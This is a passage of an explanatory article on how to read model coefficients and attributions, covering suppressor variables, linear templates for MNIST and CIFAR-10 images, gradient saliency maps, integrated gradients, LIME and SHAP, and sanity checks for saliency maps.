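a = Σw / (variance of the output)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. The balance has a variance of 2, the payday effect has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The first entry of the pattern is therefore 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1, and the second is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so a reader can use either.

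A suppressor's weight depends on how closely its noise matches the noise in the useful feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show that when the noise in the two features has equal spread and correlation c, the suppressor's weight is −c times the useful feature's weight. A correlation of 0.8 would therefore make the suppressor a serious distraction to someone reading the coefficients, while at 0.1 it would hardly stand out.

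Some other common measures have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the bank shuffles x2, the output becomes s + d minus some other applicant's d, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. Wilming and colleagues show that permutation importance and several other methods assign importance to the suppressor, while the activation pattern assigns it none. Removing the correlation between features before training doesn't always help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) finds that the suppressor can still have a nonzero weight.

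*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading of 140 is more unusual at 30 than at 70, and a good model corrects for this. If normal pressure rises by half a point a year, and each point above normal adds 0.04 to the log-odds of disease, the coefficient for age will be −0.02 per year. A doctor might conclude that growing older protects against the disease, when older and younger people are equally likely to have it.

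### Which question the weight answers

It would be wrong to call these weights errors. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the negative weight is clearly needed. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are. From these numbers one can derive the exact formula for the risk:

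log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

At a reading of 130, a patient who has eaten the example's average breakfast of 60 units of carbohydrate has a 21% chance of having diabetes, while a patient who has eaten nothing has a chance of over 99.9%. The weight on carbohydrate is right, and a doctor who ignored it would misdiagnose people, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

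Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which excludes suppressors. Someone who wants to know what the model computes has no reason to accept that definition. If a clerk enters the wrong payday and leaves the balance alone, the applicant's score changes by payday's full weight. If the applicant actually gets paid, both features rise together and the score stays the same. Whether the model "uses" payday depends on which of these changes you mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* makes a similar distinction and argues that the right explanation depends on its purpose.

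Activation patterns also have limits. Haufe and colleagues noted in their 2013 paper that for an ordinary linear regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, which an analyst could calculate without a model. The pattern also does not depend on how a model divides weight between duplicate features. The lender's two income figures get the same score whether their coefficients are −0.4 and −0.4 or −0.8 and 0. This makes the pattern more stable than the weights when features are collinear, but an engineer who wants to know whether the lender can stop collecting one of the figures needs the weights.

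Scoring features one at a time can also miss a useful combination, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. If the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses match, you can't predict it any better from one toss, but you can determine it from both. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to models with such interactions. They approximate the model by a linear one near a single case and compute the pattern of that approximation. They use the model's output instead of the true outcome because they want to explain the model, not the task. Researchers face the same choice between weights and patterns when they look for concepts inside neural networks.

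For a lender, the difference matters most when the feature is a protected characteristic such as sex. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues note that a weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits it or is removing its influence from other features. Suppose women and men are equally reliable borrowers, but women's credit scores are 10 points too low because their older accounts were in their husbands' names. If each point adds 0.05 to the log-odds of repayment, an accurate model will add 0.5 for women to correct the score. Setting this weight to zero would leave every woman with log-odds 0.5 lower than those of an equally reliable man, yet an auditor who sees the weight might suspect that the model favours women.

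## Handwritten digits read by logistic regression from 784 pixels

The features in the hospital and credit examples all had names, and their coefficients could still mislead. A deep network that reads pixels adds two difficulties. A single pixel means nothing on its own, and the network has no fixed weight for each pixel. An ordinary logistic regression on pixels isolates the first difficulty, because it still has a fixed weight for each input.

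The standard test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, usually split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe each image as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The background is black and the pen strokes are white. Researchers often divide the brightness values by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1.

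With ten possible answers, the model needs a separate list of coefficients for each digit. For digit k it computes a score from the 784 pixels:

s_k = b_k + w_k1 x1 + w_k2 x2 + ... + w_k784 x784

It then converts the ten scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_0) + exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_9))

A logistic regression that sorts 784-pixel images into ten digits has 10 × 784 = 7,840 coefficients, plus the intercepts. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of this kind labelled 92.50% of the test digits correctly, which means about 750 mistakes on 10,000 digits. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports 91.8% for another linear classifier and 98.6% for a nonlinear one. The linear model's accuracy is poor for this task but far better than guessing,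 so its coefficients must reflect something about the shapes of digits.

### One coefficient read aloud

Suppose the pixel at row 15, column 12 has a coefficient of 0.4 for the digit 3 and −0.2 for the digit 7 (invented numbers). Dividing p_3 by p_7 cancels the long denominator and leaves exp(s_3 − s_7), so the pixel affects this ratio only through the difference between its two coefficients, 0.6. Read like a coefficient in a medical table, this difference means that changing the pixel from black to white, while the other 783 stay the same, multiplies the odds of a 3 rather than a 7 by exp(0.6) = 1.82.

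A sentence interpreting one pixel's coefficient, with the other pixels held fixed, is true of every image, and a program could print thousands like it. None of them would help anyone understand how the model tells a 3 from a 7. Nobody can check them against experience, as a doctor can check the weight on living in a nursing home, because the same pixel may lie on the middle stroke of one 3, in the gap above that stroke in another, and on the stem of a 7. Holding the other pixels fixed is also strange, because a single white pixel would be a speck of dust, while a pen stroke lights up several neighbouring pixels together, which makes them collinear.

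Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, consider a similar case, in which the colour of one pixel correlates with the label "dog". They warn that such a correlation is hard to interpret and is quite likely to be a statistical accident or the result of a flaw in the training data. But a pixel's coefficient can be uninformative even when neither is the cause.

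The 0.4 also means little without this pixel's coefficients for the other nine digits. Adding 5 to all ten coefficients would raise all ten scores equally, and the increase would cancel in the softmax formula. The coefficient for a 3 would then be 5.4, but every prediction would be the same.

### Coefficients drawn as a picture

People who inspect these models usually arrange the 784 coefficients for a digit in the original 28 by 28 grid, with positive weights bright and negative weights dark, instead of reading them one at a time. The resulting picture is called a template. An image gets a high score for that digit if its strokes fall on the bright parts and miss the dark ones.

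Logistic regression needs only one template to tell 3s from 7s, with positive weights on pixels that suggest a 3 and negative weights on pixels that suggest a 7. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, on this task. Its weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, where the average 3 is the blurred picture made by averaging each pixel over all the 3s.

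A little algebra shows why these weights work. Let m3 and m7 be the two average images, and label a new image x as a 3 if it is closer to m3:

|x − m3|² < |x − m7|²

Expanding both sides cancels |x|² and leaves

2(m3 − m7)·x > |m3|² − |m7|²

The dot means multiplying matching pixels and adding the products. A classifier that chooses the nearer average is therefore linear, and its weight on each pixel is proportional to how much brighter that pixel is in the average 3 than in the average 7.

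Researchers disagree about how readable such pictures are. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows the signs of the weights of a logistic regression for the same two digits, and describes the pattern as "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin replied that the weights can be meaningfully interpreted as a difference of averages. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, attributed part of the disagreement to the use of signs. A picture of signs shows a weight of 0.001 as brightly as a weight of 1, so a noisy border 3 to 5 pixels wide appears where the weights are close to zero. But even in the 2014 picture of the actual weights, they saw something like a slightly rotated question mark, whereas a 3 and a 7 were visible in the weights of their own model.

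The models also differ in accuracy:

| Weights | Errors on test digits | What the picture looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Average 3 minus average 7 | about 5.2% | A 3 and a 7, by construction |
| The same weights after training with a penalty on large weights | about 4% | A 3 and a 7 |
| Tanay and Griffin's classifier | 2.7% | Roughly the difference of the averages |
| Logistic regression from 2014 | 1.6% | A rotated question mark |

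Among these four classifiers, the pictures of their weights get harder to read as accuracy increases. Four models trained in different ways aren't enough to establish a rule, but suppressor variables may explain the pattern. Some of the extra accuracy may come from weights that cancel noise in other pixels, and these weights needn't follow the outline of a digit.

The difference between the averages is proportional to the activation pattern of an ordinary linear regression on this task, so the clearest template mostly shows what the data look like.

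Tanay and Griffin also made up a task on which the weights are easy to read. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained weights were near zero on the left and nearly equal on the right, so a viewer can see that the classifier responds to whether the right half is white. But "the right half" refers to 5,000 pixels together, and any one of their coefficients is as unhelpful as the one for row 15, column 12.

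### Pixels that are always black

Digits sit in the middle of the grid, so some pixels near the corners are black in every training image. The coefficients of these pixels are often random numbers rather than zero.

Training usually starts from small random weights and moves each one, step by step, in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. The ordinary choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct digit. For one image, the gradient of this loss with respect to the coefficient of digit k on pixel j is

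(p_k − y_k) × x_j

where y_k is 1 if the image shows digit k and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the whole training set is the average of these products. If pixel j is always black, x_j is 0 in every image, so the average is a sum of zeros. The coefficient never moves, and it ends training with the random value it started with.

With 784 inputs, a common default is to draw the starting weights at random between −1/28 and 1/28, or about ±0.036. Corner pixels that are zero in every training image keep their starting weights, which appear as speckles in the corners of a template. A viewer could easily conclude that the model relies on the corners. For images like those in training, these weights have no effect, because the model multiplies them by zero. But if a dirty scanner leaves a white line across 20 of these pixels, the model will add their 20 random starting weights to each score.

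*Autoencoder Node Saliency* (2017) shows a similar pattern in the weights of a network trained to reproduce MNIST digits. Most weights are near zero, and the larger positive and negative ones lie at the borders of the image. These larger weights may be left over from the network's starting values.

Lipton describes a kind of transparency that concerns the training method, and notes that training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models. The coefficients of always-black pixels are an exception, because every value fits the training data equally well. Two runs with different random starts will therefore give these pixels different coefficients. A penalty on large coefficients removes the problem by pulling the unused ones towards zero.

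Baek and colleagues get clean corners in another way. Their harmonic loss treats the 784 weights for each digit as an image and measures its distance d_k from the input. The probabilities are

p_k = (1/d_k^n) / (1/d_0^n + 1/d_1^n + ... + 1/d_9^n)

where n is a number the researchers choose. The closer an input is to a digit's weights, the higher that digit's probability. A non-zero weight on an always-black pixel now puts the template a little further from every image, including images of its own digit. The loss therefore depends on this weight, and training can change it.

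Baek and colleagues trained one model with cross-entropy loss and another with harmonic loss, both with a 784 by 10 matrix of weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 92.50% for cross-entropy and 92.49% for harmonic loss. But the harmonic model's weights looked like typical images of the digits, and most weights near the edge were almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy model's weights had a cluttered background, which Baek and colleagues attribute to the loss giving no incentive to remove irrelevant weights.

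The harmonic model isn't a logistic regression, since its probabilities depend on distances. But its most probable digit is the one with the nearest template, and the algebra for the average 3 and the average 7 shows that this is a linear rule. So two classifiers with the same kind of decision rule and the same accuracy can have weights that look very different when drawn. A harmonic weight can at least be read as roughly how bright a typical 3 is at that position. Still, it describes only one position in the grid, and a reader has to combine it with hundreds of others to recognize a 3.

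### Scrambling the pixels

Suppose you rearrange the 784 pixels of every training and test image in the same random order. Each digit now looks like television static to a person, but the change makes no important difference to a logistic regression, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Three pixels with brightness 1, 0 and 1 and weights 2, −1 and 0.5 give a score of 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the third pixel moves to the front and its weight moves with it, the pixels are 1, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.5, 2 and −1, and the score is still 2.5. In the same way, any set of coefficients for the original digits can be rearranged to give the same predictions for the scrambled ones. A model trained on scrambled digits can therefore reach the same 92.5% accuracy.

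Its template, however, looks like noise. If you put the weights back in the original order, the blurred digit reappears. Alongside their own pictures of MNIST weights, Mehta and colleagues warn that the model receives the pixels as one long row, with no explicit information about their two-dimensional arrangement.

People can see the digit in a template only when the weights are arranged in a grid, and neither the grid nor the viewer is part of the model. The hospital's table would still be readable if its rows were reordered, because "lives in a nursing home" means the same on line 40 as on line 2.

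The scrambled template has lost no information, because anyone with the original order can restore it, and it still describes the model accurately. But people recognise strokes in the restored template, and the model has no coefficient for a stroke, which is a pattern across many pixels.

### Shifting the digit

A handwritten 7 is still a 7 when shifted slightly to the right. Suppose its stem is a vertical line of 20 white pixels in column 14, where each pixel has a weight of 0.1 in favour of a 7. The stem then adds 2.0 to the log-odds of a 7. Suppose the weights three columns to the right are −0.1, perhaps because 3s often have ink there. If the stem moves there, it subtracts 2.0 instead, and the odds of a 7 fall by a factor of exp(4), or about 55.

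The arithmetic is still just as easy to inspect, but the coefficients that applied to the stem in the first image don't apply to it in the second. In a hospital's model, by contrast, a 70-year-old patient who moves to the next bed is still 70, and the same coefficient applies to their age.

*Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports about 90% accuracy for a logistic regression on MNIST, and notes that the model tolerates little shifting, rotation or change of size because it works directly on the flattened pixels. The makers of MNIST centred the digits, which hides much of this problem. Photographs lack this centring, and a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, notes that "All pixels change when the camera moves!" The lecture shows a portrait next to three altered copies,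 one with parts covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are equally far from the original when measured pixel by pixel.

### Reversing black and white

Shifting the digits makes a linear model's task harder, but swapping black and white can make it impossible. People read white digits on a black page as easily as black digits on a white one. Suppose each class contains both versions of every image. If grey is 0, black is −1 and white is 1, swapping the colours turns an image x into −x.

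Let the model compute f(x) = w·x + b and answer "3" when this is positive and "7" when it is negative. Let x be a 3 and z a 7. To label both versions of both images correctly, the model would have to satisfy three conditions that can't all be true:

1. f(x) and f(−x) are both positive, and they add up to 2b, so b is positive.
2. f(z) and f(−z) are both negative, and they also add up to 2b, so b is negative.
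3. But b is a single number, so it can't be both.

No choice of weights avoids this, however many pixels or training images there are. Coding black as 0 and white as 1 doesn't help, because the scores of an image and its reverse still add up to the same constant for every image. The proof also limits accuracy to 75% when there are equally many 3s and 7s. If b is positive, the model mislabels at least one version of every 7, and if b is negative, it mislabels at least one version of every 3. The template is no longer useful either, because each class now averages out to plain grey and the difference between the averages is blank.

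Li and colleagues include the two-pixel version among their hard cases for a linear classifier. One class contains points whose two values have the same sign, and the other contains points whose signs differ. Adding an interaction term solves the problem, since (−x1)(−x2) = x1x2.

*Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs* (2021) shows the importance of pairs by breaking down a small network's scores on MNIST into contributions from single pixels and from pairs of pixels. The single-pixel scores look somewhat like digits. The pair scores show which pixels should match and which should differ. For a zero, they show the contrast between the empty middle and the ring of ink around it. This is much closer to how a person would describe a zero, and no coefficient on a single pixel can express it.

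Natural images can come close to this situation without anyone reversing them. For the 2014 dictionary-learning paper, researchers cut patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of textures and trained classifiers to tell bark from woodgrain. A linear classifier was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, while a nonlinear one was right 98.5% of the time. On a second pair of textures, the figures were 49.1% and 90.1%. This is probably because a patch can start anywhere in the texture, so every position is about as likely to be light as dark in both classes, and the classes differ only in how neighbouring pixels vary together.

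### Templates for colour photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars, horses, deer and ships. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 features, so a linear classifier needs 30,720 coefficients. In *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*, such a classifier labelled 40.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 72.6% even when the task was reduced to separating deer from horses.

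A linear classifier has one template per category, and one template can't capture several distinct forms of the same thing, as Johnson (2019) explains in lecture slides from the University of Michigan. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes from a Stanford course, gives two examples. The horse template seems to have two heads because some horses in the photographs face left and others face right. The car template is red, which suggests that the collection has more red cars than cars of any other colour.

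The horse template has two heads because it is a compromise that gives some credit to both kinds of photograph, so it doesn't show what a real horse looks like. Similarly, the red car template reflects the photographs in the training set rather than cars in general. The templates also depend on choices made in training. Slides from the University of British Columbia show them changing as the penalty on large weights grows, from a version that may fit the training images too closely to one that may be too smooth.

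Deep networks do far better on the same photographs. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports up to 98.4% accuracy for the networks it introduces. These networks also gave the same answer in 99.9% of tests that shifted an image by whole pixels and wrapped the pixels pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) lists 99.5% for the Vision Transformer, a network that analyses an image in patches.

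Part of this lead comes from extra training data, since both networks had first trained on other, larger image collections. Extra layers alone are not enough to match them, since a network with three hidden layers that took the pixels as one flat list was right only about half the time. Scrambling the pixels would make no difference to that network either. The networks that score above 98% use information about which pixels are close together.

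### A shorter list of weights

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution". This is also true for digits, where each pixel's exact contribution to the score is its brightness multiplied by its coefficient. But someone could check the full calculation for an image and still not know what made it look like a 3. The arithmetic is an explanation only if the inputs mean something to the reader, as Lipton's definition of decomposability requires.

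Some researchers blame the number of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) acknowledges that linear models with hundreds of features are not very interpretable, and mentions the lasso as a remedy. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that people usually call a linear model truly interpretable only if few of its weights are non-zero.

In *Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020) shrank MNIST images to 7 by 7 pixels and used linear models to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. When they kept only the ten largest of the 49 weights, without retraining, both a ridge and a lasso model scored 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A list of the top ten coefficients therefore leaves out most of what such a model uses, although models retrained on ten pixels might do better.

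The result was very different when a deep network chose new weights for each image. Accuracy was 99.4% with a single non-zero weight per image, so the explanation for each digit is just one pixel and its weight. But the sign of that weight gives the answer, and the network had to recognise the digit to choose it. The explanation shows only the final multiplication and leaves out how the network recognised the digit.

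## Photographs, and the gradient as a stand-in for the coefficient

A deep network has no fixed coefficient for each pixel. The usual substitute is to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel at a given photograph, and treat those values as the coefficients for that photograph. A saliency map displays them as an image.

### Coefficients from a Taylor expansion

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model. If I is the list of pixel values in an image and S is the score for one class, such as "zebra", then

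S(I) = w·I + b

They consider it easy to see that the size of each weight in w defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but near any particular image I0 it is close to one:

S(I) ≈ S(I0) + w·(I − I0)

Here w is the gradient of S at I0. The approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point and has the same slope there. Suppose a photograph has a zebra score of 12, and the gradient for one pixel is 0.5. Brightening that pixel by 0.1 should then raise the score to about 12.05. In another photograph, the gradient for the same pixel might be −0.2.

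To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each gradient and, for a colour photograph, keep the largest of each pixel's three values. A map is quick to make because software can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the layers.

They tried this on a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection. The maps contained information about where the objects were. The team used them to pick out likely object and background pixels, extended these to a whole region by matching colours, and drew a box around it. The network's training data didn't include the position of any object, yet in a 2013 contest this method located objects with an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Part of this accuracy came from the colour matching, which the team added because a map may mark only the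 most distinctive part of an object.

The argument's first step, inferring importance from weight, is doubtful even for a linear model. In the bank's payday example, a feature with no information about repayment had a large weight because it cancelled noise. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, use the same arithmetic to show that noise can largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights, and therefore of its gradient. They also found that in VGG16, a widely used image network, directions learned from data captured more of the information in the units' inputs than the units' own weights did. This suggests that much of the weight inside a deep network also cancels noise.

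### New coefficients in every region

For many image networks, the Taylor formula is exact over a small range. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero. A ReLU is "on" when its sum is positive. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

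*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the possible inputs divide into regions, with one linear formula in each. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), each region corresponds to one pattern of which units are on and which are off. When a change to the image crosses a boundary between regions, a unit switches on or off and the coefficients usually change.

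Two ReLUs are enough to build a contrast detector for neighbouring pixels x1 and x2. One unit computes x1 − x2, the other computes x2 − x1, and the score is the sum of their activations:

f = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

If the first pixel is brighter, only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (1, −1). If the second is brighter, the gradient is (−1, 1). Over many photographs in which each pixel is equally likely to be the brighter one, the gradient averages (0, 0). Someone who used this average as a pair of coefficients would conclude that neither pixel matters, even though the score depends only on these two pixels.

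Averaging the absolute values instead gives (1, 1), which at least shows that both pixels matter. But the score doesn't change when both pixels become brighter by 0.1, although a reader who sees (1, 1) might expect it to rise by 0.2.

Large networks have many more boundaries. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion, so doubling the units roughly halves it.

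The number of regions is far below the theoretical maximum, and switching one unit on or off may hardly change the coefficients. But two photographs can differ in the states of many units. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

### The same map for every digit

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that this use of the gradient fails even for the linear model that motivates it. A linear digit classifier has the same gradient, and therefore the same map, for a neat 3, a messy 3 and a blank page, so the map can't show which pixels led to a particular image's score. The maps of deep networks do vary between images, but Fong and Vedaldi think the same problem may explain why these maps are diffuse, with strong responses in areas that seem irrelevant.

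The gradient measures the effect of any small change, including brightening a pixel that is black. Fong and Vedaldi were interested in the effect of deleting parts of the image. Suppose we multiply each pixel by a number m, where 1 keeps the pixel as it is and 0 turns it black. Starting from the full image, the score changes with m at a rate equal to the gradient times the pixel's value.

For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the feature's value, so gradient times input is the counterpart of one patient's contributions.

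Fong and Vedaldi's own method blurs part of the photograph instead of changing it by an infinitesimal amount. A program searches for the smallest region that makes the score collapse when blurred. Anyone can check the result by editing the photograph. Another method had highlighted the back bumper in a picture of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. The search tends to find tiny artificial patterns that confuse the network without hiding the object, so Fong and Vedaldi had to restrict it to smooth, simple regions.

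### A feature with a gradient of zero

Multiplying by the input doesn't help if the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the gradient times the input is also zero. Yet x is the only feature, and it raised the output from 0 to 1. An image network could behave like this if a few stripes were enough for the highest possible zebra score. In a photograph with dozens of stripes, the gradient would then be zero for every stripe.

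Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, follows a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. Each feature's contribution is

(value − baseline value) × (average gradient along the path)

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the contribution of x is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which accounts for the whole rise. For any network of this kind, the contributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path usually gets within 5% of the exact answer.

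The contributions depend on the baseline. Suppose the contrast detector receives pixels of 0.8 and 0.3, so its score is 0.5. The first pixel is brighter along the whole path from a black image, so the gradient is always (1, −1) and the contributions are 0.8 and −0.3. The gradient is the same along the path from a white image, but the contributions are (0.8 − 1) × 1 = −0.2 and (0.3 − 1) × (−1) = 0.7. Both pairs add up to 0.5, but with the white baseline the positive contribution comes from the dark pixel instead of the bright one.

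Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects, although they acknowledge that an image of random noise doesn't either. With a black baseline, any completely black pixel gets a contribution of zero, which would include those in a zebra's black stripes.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method in a wider family that meets a few reasonable requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new results using different sets of requirements. These proofs justify integrated gradients only for people who accept the requirements, and none of them shows which baseline to use.

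### Weights for patches

LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, can explain a model's prediction for a photograph without gradients. Both fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered versions of that photograph, usually with patches of neighbouring pixels as the features.

A program might cut the photograph into 50 patches and make thousands of copies, hiding a different selection of patches in each, for example by painting them grey. It runs the network on every copy and records the score. The result is a table with 50 yes-or-no features, one for each patch, and a linear regression on it gives each patch a coefficient. LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. SHAP weights the copies so that each coefficient is the patch's SHAP value, which is how much the patch adds to the score when it is revealed, averaged over different orders of revealing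 the patches.

Suppose a photograph shows two cats in separate patches, and the network gives a cat score of 1 if at least one cat is visible and 0 if neither is. There are four possible copies of the photograph, with both cats visible, only one or the other visible, or both hidden. A regression that weights these copies equally gives each cat a coefficient of 0.5, and so does SHAP. But LIME may give almost no weight to the copy with both cats hidden, because it differs most from the original. The other three copies all score 1, so each cat's coefficient drops to about 0. If one patch had contained both cats, its coefficient would have been 1.

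The choice of patches therefore determines, before the network processes any copies, which parts of the image can get a coefficient. If a patch covers a dog's ear and some of the fence behind it, no coefficient can separate the two. The method of hiding a patch also matters, because a network may react to a grey rectangle as well as to the missing ear. Patch 12 covers something different in the next photograph, so its coefficient applies only to this one.

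Even with two pixels and no patches, the methods disagree. These are their results for the contrast detector with pixels of 0.8 and 0.3:

| Method | First pixel (0.8) | Second pixel (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| SHAP, black baseline | 0.5 | 0 |
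| SHAP, white baseline | 0 | 0.5 |

The values in every row except the first add up to the score of 0.5. SHAP with a black baseline gives the second pixel zero because that pixel adds 0.3 when it appears first and subtracts 0.3 when it appears second. None of the rows shows that the score depends on the difference between the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

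*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and concludes that all of them depend on assumptions. LIME depends on which copies count as close to the original, and SHAP on what it means for a feature to be absent. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (The correlation would be 1 if two methods always put the features in the same order, and about 0 if the orders were unrelated.) It proposes a ten-item checklist so that researchers who publish a map also report the choices behind it.

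### Maps of networks with random weights

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to say which method is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that a map should change when the network it explains changes.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency maps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer and working down until nothing it had learned was left. After each step, the paper compared new maps with the originals. It repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

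The gradient maps changed when weights were randomized, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, which produces much crisper pictures.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, when positive and negative values were kept apart. But in a map of a bird, the outline was still visible after several more steps of randomization, so someone looking at the map could easily have missed that the network no longer worked. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input, which copies the photograph into the map. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the input still dominated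 the product.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new digits. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but integrated gradients and gradient times input still clearly showed the digit.

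The maps from guided backpropagation resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues offer an explanation based on a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter across the image and adds up the positive results. Away from the border, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. This pattern stays the same across a patch of clear sky and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient. The researchers think something similar may happen in deeper networks.

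A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), repeated the test with random weights. The random weights changed the output of every method in the study that passes the gradient back through the layers unmodified.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original test was unfair to guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map may highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may do the same. Similar maps from the trained and untrained networks are therefore weak evidence about the method.

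They designed tasks in which the label depends on only one of two objects. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both networks were right 99% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The network was right about 77% of the time, and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso.

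Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They don't conclude that it is a good method. They agree that a map should depend on the network, but think the test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

People often want to know whether changing a feature would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing at this for flexible models such as neural networks.

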